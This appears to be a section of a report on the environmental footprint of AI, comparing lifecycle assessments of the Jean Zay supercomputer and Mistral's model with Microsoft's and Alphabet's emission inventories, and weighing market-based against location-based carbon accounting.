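The newest assessment, *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, covers the H100 section of the supercomputer Jean Zay. It measures the impacts of one hour of computing on one GPU and of the whole training of Lucie 7B. The researchers counted the computers, storage, power equipment and cooling. They left out staff and the building, which is more than 50 years old, and treated transport as negligible. They assumed that computers last 10 years, storage 9, cooling equipment 20 and power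 equipment 25. The French grid emitted only 21.7 g per kWh.

On these assumptions, this part of Jean Zay emits 417.5 tonnes a year, or 36.7 g per GPU-hour. Training Lucie took 574,564 GPU-hours, so it emitted about 21 tonnes. At the 500 tonnes per megawatt of the Marcoussis shell, a new building for the roughly 1 MW that these computers draw would add only about 10 tonnes a year, spread over 50 years.

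### Climate, water and metals

The table shows each source's share of each effect. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (Willison, 2025) reproduces Mistral's breakdown, which counts cooling water together with electricity.

| Study and effect | Electricity | Building and its plant | Computers | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK data centre, all effects combined | Largest | No figure | Second, with the electricity network | No figure |
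| Microsoft, climate | At least 85–90% | At most 10–15% with the next two columns | Included at left | Included at left |
| Mistral, climate | 85.5% | Under 1% | 11% | About 3% |
| Mistral, water | 91% | Under 1% | 5% | About 3% |
| Mistral, metals and minerals | 29% | 1.5% | 61% | About 8% |
| Jean Zay, climate | 54% | 10% (plant only) | 32% | 4% |

For Mistral's model, electricity causes most of the climate effect, while manufacturing causes most of the metal depletion. Power stations burn fuel for as long as the servers run, but the metal in a server is mined only once. Electricity still accounts for 29% of metal depletion because power stations and grids also contain metal.

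If Mistral's servers lasted twice as long and did the same work, metal depletion would fall by about 30% but emissions by only 5 or 6%. Cleaner electricity would cut emissions sharply but wouldn't change the amount of metal in the servers.

Results for metals also depend on how analysts weight each metal. Mistral counts a kilogram of gold as 2.35 kg of antimony, but a kilogram of copper as 0.16 milligrams of antimony. With those weights, the copper heatsink that dominates Falk and colleagues' results for the A100 chip would add very little to the total. Both studies attribute most metal depletion to manufacturing, but they may be measuring the loss of different metals.

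Water used in manufacturing is even less certain. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, an assessment of the AI model Moshi, leaves it out, although the researchers expect it to be considerable. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of language models, uses a figure of 3 millilitres per GPU-hour over a four-year life, or about 105 litres per GPU. The deliberately high estimate for chip plants earlier in this report was 12,500 litres.

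Jean Zay uses about 0.9 kWh per GPU-hour. If cooling and power stations together consumed 2.6 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, the average for large American sites, manufacturing would account for 0.1% of the water under the low estimate and 13% under the high one. Mistral's 5% falls between them. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* reports that one major operator attributes more than 99% of its water footprint to its supply chain. This doesn't contradict Mistral's figure, because a company's supply chain can include far more than computers.

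### Mistral's figures for one response

Mistral also estimated that one more 400-token response from its assistant, Le Chat, about a page of text, emits 1.14 g of CO2e, consumes 45 mL of water and depletes metals equivalent to 0.16 mg of antimony. These figures exclude the user's device. About 18 billion such responses would emit as much CO2e as the model's entire published footprint.

Mistral's figure of 45 mL is about 170 times the 0.26 mL that Google reported for a median Gemini prompt. Google left out water used at power stations, but adding it at American rates raises Google's figure to only 0.7 to 1.3 mL. Manufacturing explains little of the remaining gap, since it accounts for only 5% of water use in Mistral's breakdown.

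Mistral gives no electricity figure for a response, but a rough estimate from its emissions figure helps check its water figure. If electricity caused all the emissions and the grid emitted 366 g per kWh, the average for Google's sites, a response would use about 3 Wh. Its water use would then be more than 14 litres per kWh, well above even the 8 litres that Guidi and Dominici assign to hydropower.

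If the electricity emitted 58 g per kWh, one estimate for the French grid, the response would take about 20 Wh and its water use would be a plausible 2.3 litres per kWh. But 20 Wh is about 80 times Google's figure for a median prompt. A page of text is probably longer than the median Gemini answer, and Large 2 is an older model that may use its servers less efficiently. Without an energy measurement, outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap these differences explain, so the two companies' figures are a poor basis for deciding whose chatbot is cleaner.

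Mistral found that, for the same amount of text, a model's footprint is roughly proportional to its size. Users can therefore reduce their footprint more by choosing a smaller model than by cutting a few words from a prompt.

### Four choices that move the shares

Jean Zay's published figures make it possible to change one assumption at a time. In the first row below, manufacturing accounts for 42% of emissions. The researchers put it at 46% because they count refrigerant leaks and generator fuel as manufacturing.

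| Assumption | Manufacturing's share of emissions |
|---|---|
| As published, with leaks and generator fuel counted separately | 42% |
| Count the computers' electricity but not their manufacture | 15% |
| Count the computers' manufacture but not their electricity | 76% |
| Leave out the computers and storage altogether | 42% |
| Grid at 400 g per kWh | 4% |
| Computers last 5 years | 51% |
| Computers last 3 years | 59% |
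| Clean-power contracts reduce electricity emissions to zero | 91% |

The share changes a great deal if a study counts the computers' electricity but not their manufacture, or the reverse. Leaving out both happens to give the same 42%, but it removes three-quarters of the emissions. The Marcoussis study also left out both, which did change its result because the servers' electricity was large compared with everything else.

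Manufacturing's share of emissions depends partly on which grid supplies the power. Making the hardware emits an estimated 15 g or so per GPU-hour at Jean Zay and about 13 g in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. But *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* assumes a much dirtier grid, at 332 g per kWh. On that grid, Jean Zay's 0.9 kWh per GPU-hour would emit about 300 g, and manufacturing's share would be only 4%. The French result is a reasonable guide to a data centre on a very clean grid, but not to a typical American one.

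The shares also depend on how long the equipment is assumed to last. The 10-year life assumed for the Jean Zay supercomputer consists of about six years of intensive computing and four of lighter use. Spreading emissions over all ten years is fair if the lighter use happens and does work that would otherwise need other machines. A 10-year life is the wrong assumption for a company that scraps its GPUs after three years.

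Studies differ in whether they count clean-power contracts. Market-based accounting does count them, so the result for a data centre on a coal-burning grid can resemble that for one on a carbon-free grid.

A credit for useful heat could change the result even more. Jean Zay supplies about 6,500 MWh of heat a year to nearby buildings, but the researchers don't deduct any credit for this from its emissions. If that heat replaced gas at 200 g per kWh, it would avoid 1,300 tonnes a year. The H100 section uses 47% of the supercomputer's electricity, so its share of the credit would be about 610 tonnes, more than the section's entire footprint. Excluding the credit is cautious, because the heating network might otherwise have used another clean source. But the heat has value, so reporting it separately is better than ignoring it.

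### What the companies report

Annual company inventories cover more equipment than any lifecycle study, but they also include offices, consumer products and services, and they count new servers and buildings in full in the year of purchase.

The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) with those for Alphabet, Google's parent company, from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*. Capital goods are long-lived purchases such as buildings and servers. Alphabet's capital goods line also includes a small amount for the use of products it has sold. The electricity lines include a little purchased heat and cooling.

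| Million tCO2e | Microsoft, year to June 2025 | Alphabet, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital goods | 9.04 | 8.98 |
| Purchased goods and services | 5.13 | 4.02 |
| Electricity, location-based | 12.03 | 15.15 |
| Electricity, market-based | 2.71 | 2.82 |
| Freight | 0.82 | 1.07 |
| Business travel | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Commuting | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Everything else | 2.90 | 1.37 |
| Total with location-based electricity | 30.4 | 31.2 |
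| Total with market-based electricity | 21.1 | 18.8 |

Whether capital goods or electricity accounted for more emissions depends on the accounting method. Capital goods accounted for more than three times as much as electricity at both companies under the market-based method, but three-quarters as much at Microsoft and three-fifths as much at Alphabet under the location-based method. Even the location-based totals slightly understate electricity's emissions, because "everything else" includes emissions from fuel supply and grid losses, which both companies calculate by the market-based method.

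Google's construction emissions show the same effect. The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two* puts them at about 2.3 million tonnes in 2025. That is 82% of Alphabet's market-based electricity emissions but 15% of its location-based ones. The 15% is slightly above the earlier upper estimate of one-eighth for all American data centres, which is plausible for a company building so quickly.

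The same article describes construction as about a fifth of Google's scope 3 emissions, based on a smaller total that Google uses to track its climate goals. According to ESG Dive, that total excludes some food and other purchases that Google considers peripheral, and deducts certificates for clean electricity in the supply chain and for cleaner aviation fuel. Construction is about a seventh of Alphabet's full scope 3 total of 15.9 million tonnes.

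Amazon's company-wide total is a weaker indicator of data centre emissions. It includes the company's huge online shopping business, according to Changemakr Asia's *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*, so an increase in parcel deliveries would raise it even if Amazon built no data centres. Quartz (2026) reports a 16% rise in Amazon's emissions alongside a 25% rise in Google's supply chain emissions, but the two figures cover different activities.

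#### Travel and commuting

Business travel and commuting together account for less than 2% of either company's total emissions when electricity is counted by the location-based method. Most of that has little to do with data centres, because both companies have large office workforces. Microsoft's commuting emissions equal 2.4% of its location-based electricity emissions, about ten times the share for all vehicle trips at CA3.

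The commuting figures are also rough. Microsoft surveys staff and contractors at its headquarters near Seattle, then uses attendance records to estimate commuting worldwide. The estimate uses vehicle data published in 2012 and includes heating, cooling and electricity for people who work at home. A better survey could change the commuting figure considerably without affecting the ranking of electricity and hardware.

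### The case for and against market-based accounting

Under market-based accounting, a company gets credit for its clean energy contracts, which it can control. A single customer can do little to change a grid's average emissions, but a large one can help a developer finance a new wind farm by signing a long contract. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) says the company signed agreements for more than 12 GW of new clean energy in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined. Under location-based accounting, Google gets almost no credit for these agreements, except where they make its local grids cleaner.

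The method also gives credit for purchases that probably change very little. Until February 2025, Microsoft bought certificates from existing renewable plants under short-term agreements. Each certificate lets the buyer claim a megawatt-hour of renewable power without buying the electricity itself. Such plants would usually have run anyway. Microsoft now prefers to spend the money on long-term contracts.

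The change raised Microsoft's market-based electricity emissions from 0.26 million tonnes to 2.71 million in a year, while location-based emissions rose by only 21%. Microsoft's *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026) reports that electricity's share of the company's total emissions rose from nearly 2% to 13%. Emissions from capital goods grew by 44% over the same year, but their ratio to market-based electricity emissions fell from 24 to 3.3.

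The gap between the two methods is even larger for North America, where Microsoft's electricity use caused 6.27 million tonnes of emissions by the location-based method and 1,232 tonnes by the market-based one. The market-based figure is about what transport and building work emitted for the single 5 MW data centre at Marcoussis. It is not a realistic estimate of emissions from the power stations that supplied Microsoft's American sites, though it may be correct under the rules.

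Both companies also report 100% renewable electricity, although neither has market-based emissions of zero. Microsoft's percentage includes renewable power already on the grid. Its own purchases matched 34.5 of the 37.0 TWh it used. If the remaining 2.5 TWh had caused all 2.71 million tonnes of its market-based emissions, that electricity would have emitted about 1,090 g per kWh, more than most coal power. Microsoft therefore probably bought some renewable power in markets where it did not use the electricity, which counted towards its target but did not lower its reported emissions in the markets where it did.

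Another problem is double counting. Suppose a data centre company claims all the output of a wind farm. Its neighbours should then calculate their emissions using a grid rate that excludes that wind farm, known as the residual mix. According to Ernst & Young's report, comprehensive residual figures exist only for Europe. Elsewhere, the neighbours use the grid average, which still includes the wind power the company has claimed.

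Computer Weekly reports that the Kairos Fellowship, a campaign group, accused Google of using clean power bought elsewhere to obscure its real emissions. The criticism is fair when a company publicises only the lower figure, but Alphabet gives both in its inventory for 2025, so readers can compare them. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* argues that current accounting rules for "green" electricity do little to speed up the move to clean power.

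Matching certificates to electricity use by the hour would stop a company from using solar power generated at noon to cover servers running at midnight. Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* reports that in 2025 Google began using certificates that record when the power was generated, in line with a proposed change to the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Hourly matching would not settle whether the solar farm would have existed without the contract.

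The location-based method is better for comparing emissions from hardware and electricity. Market-based accounts put emissions from contracted clean electricity at or near zero, but hardware suppliers often lack similar contracts, so part of the apparent gap between hardware and electricity reflects who signed contracts. If chipmakers bought enough certificates, the emissions attributed to hardware would fall too, even if nothing changed at their factories. Market-based figures are more useful for checking whether a company is paying for clean power, provided it separates long-term contracts for new power plants from other purchases.

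### Missing data and limited checks

The largest gap in the lifecycle studies is missing data from manufacturers. Mistral had to approximate the effects of making GPUs, even though those effects account for a significant part of its results. Carbone 4 wants Nvidia and other firms in the supply chain to disclose more. Nvidia's published footprints have helped, but they cover only part of a server. Some suppliers did not provide the data Microsoft's researchers requested for their cooling study.

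Company inventories have the same problem. Alphabet uses data from suppliers and other partners for about 2% of its emissions from purchased goods and services and about 7% of those from capital goods. Microsoft's figures are 60% and 78%, but they don't mean that it has measurements for most of its hardware, because for many suppliers it multiplies the supplier's emissions per dollar of revenue by the amount it spent. This method assumes that a dollar spent on an AI chip causes the same emissions as a dollar spent on the supplier's other products.

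When suppliers don't report their emissions, both companies often estimate them by multiplying spending by the industry's average emissions per unit of spending. They adjust for general inflation, but if scarcity raises the price of AI chips, estimated emissions can rise without any extra manufacturing.

Some operating data are estimates too. Most Microsoft sites have no meters for the water they discharge, so the company uses typical rates to calculate how much water its data centres consume. Where Alphabet has no records of refrigerant leaks, it assumes that 20% of the refrigerant leaks each year. This is the same rate used at San José and twenty times the rate used at CA3.

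Accountants have reviewed both inventories, but not in depth. Ernst & Young mainly analysed Alphabet's figures and questioned the people responsible for them, which provides much less assurance than a full examination. Deloitte's review of Microsoft's inventory covers only the latest year, so it does not verify the company's emissions trend.

Two outside consultancies reviewed Mistral's study. But its published breakdown combines training with answering users' requests, as Willison complains, so readers cannot work out how the footprint would change if more people used the model.

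The Jean Zay study had no formal outside review, and it contains two errors. The researchers multiply 14 kg of leaked refrigerant by a warming factor of 1,430 and get 15 tonnes of CO2 equivalent instead of 20. They also estimate that training Lucie consumed 76 cubic metres of water on site, by applying Lucie's 5% share of the H100 section to the whole supercomputer's water use. That section uses less than half of the supercomputer's electricity, so if water use is proportional to electricity use, the figure should be about 36 cubic metres.

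Neither slip changes the main result, and both are easy to find because the researchers published their inputs. Leaving out power-station water matters more, because at the 0.86 litres per kilowatt-hour they cite for French electricity, it would add about 450 cubic metres, more than ten times the corrected figure for the site. The emissions total also excludes failed runs and earlier experiments, so developing Lucie emitted more than the 21 tonnes for its final training.

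Schön and colleagues recommend replacing self-reporting with independent verification and standardised public figures. This would help most with hardware. An auditor can check a data centre's electricity use against its bills, but only the factories have the production data needed to check the footprint of its chips.
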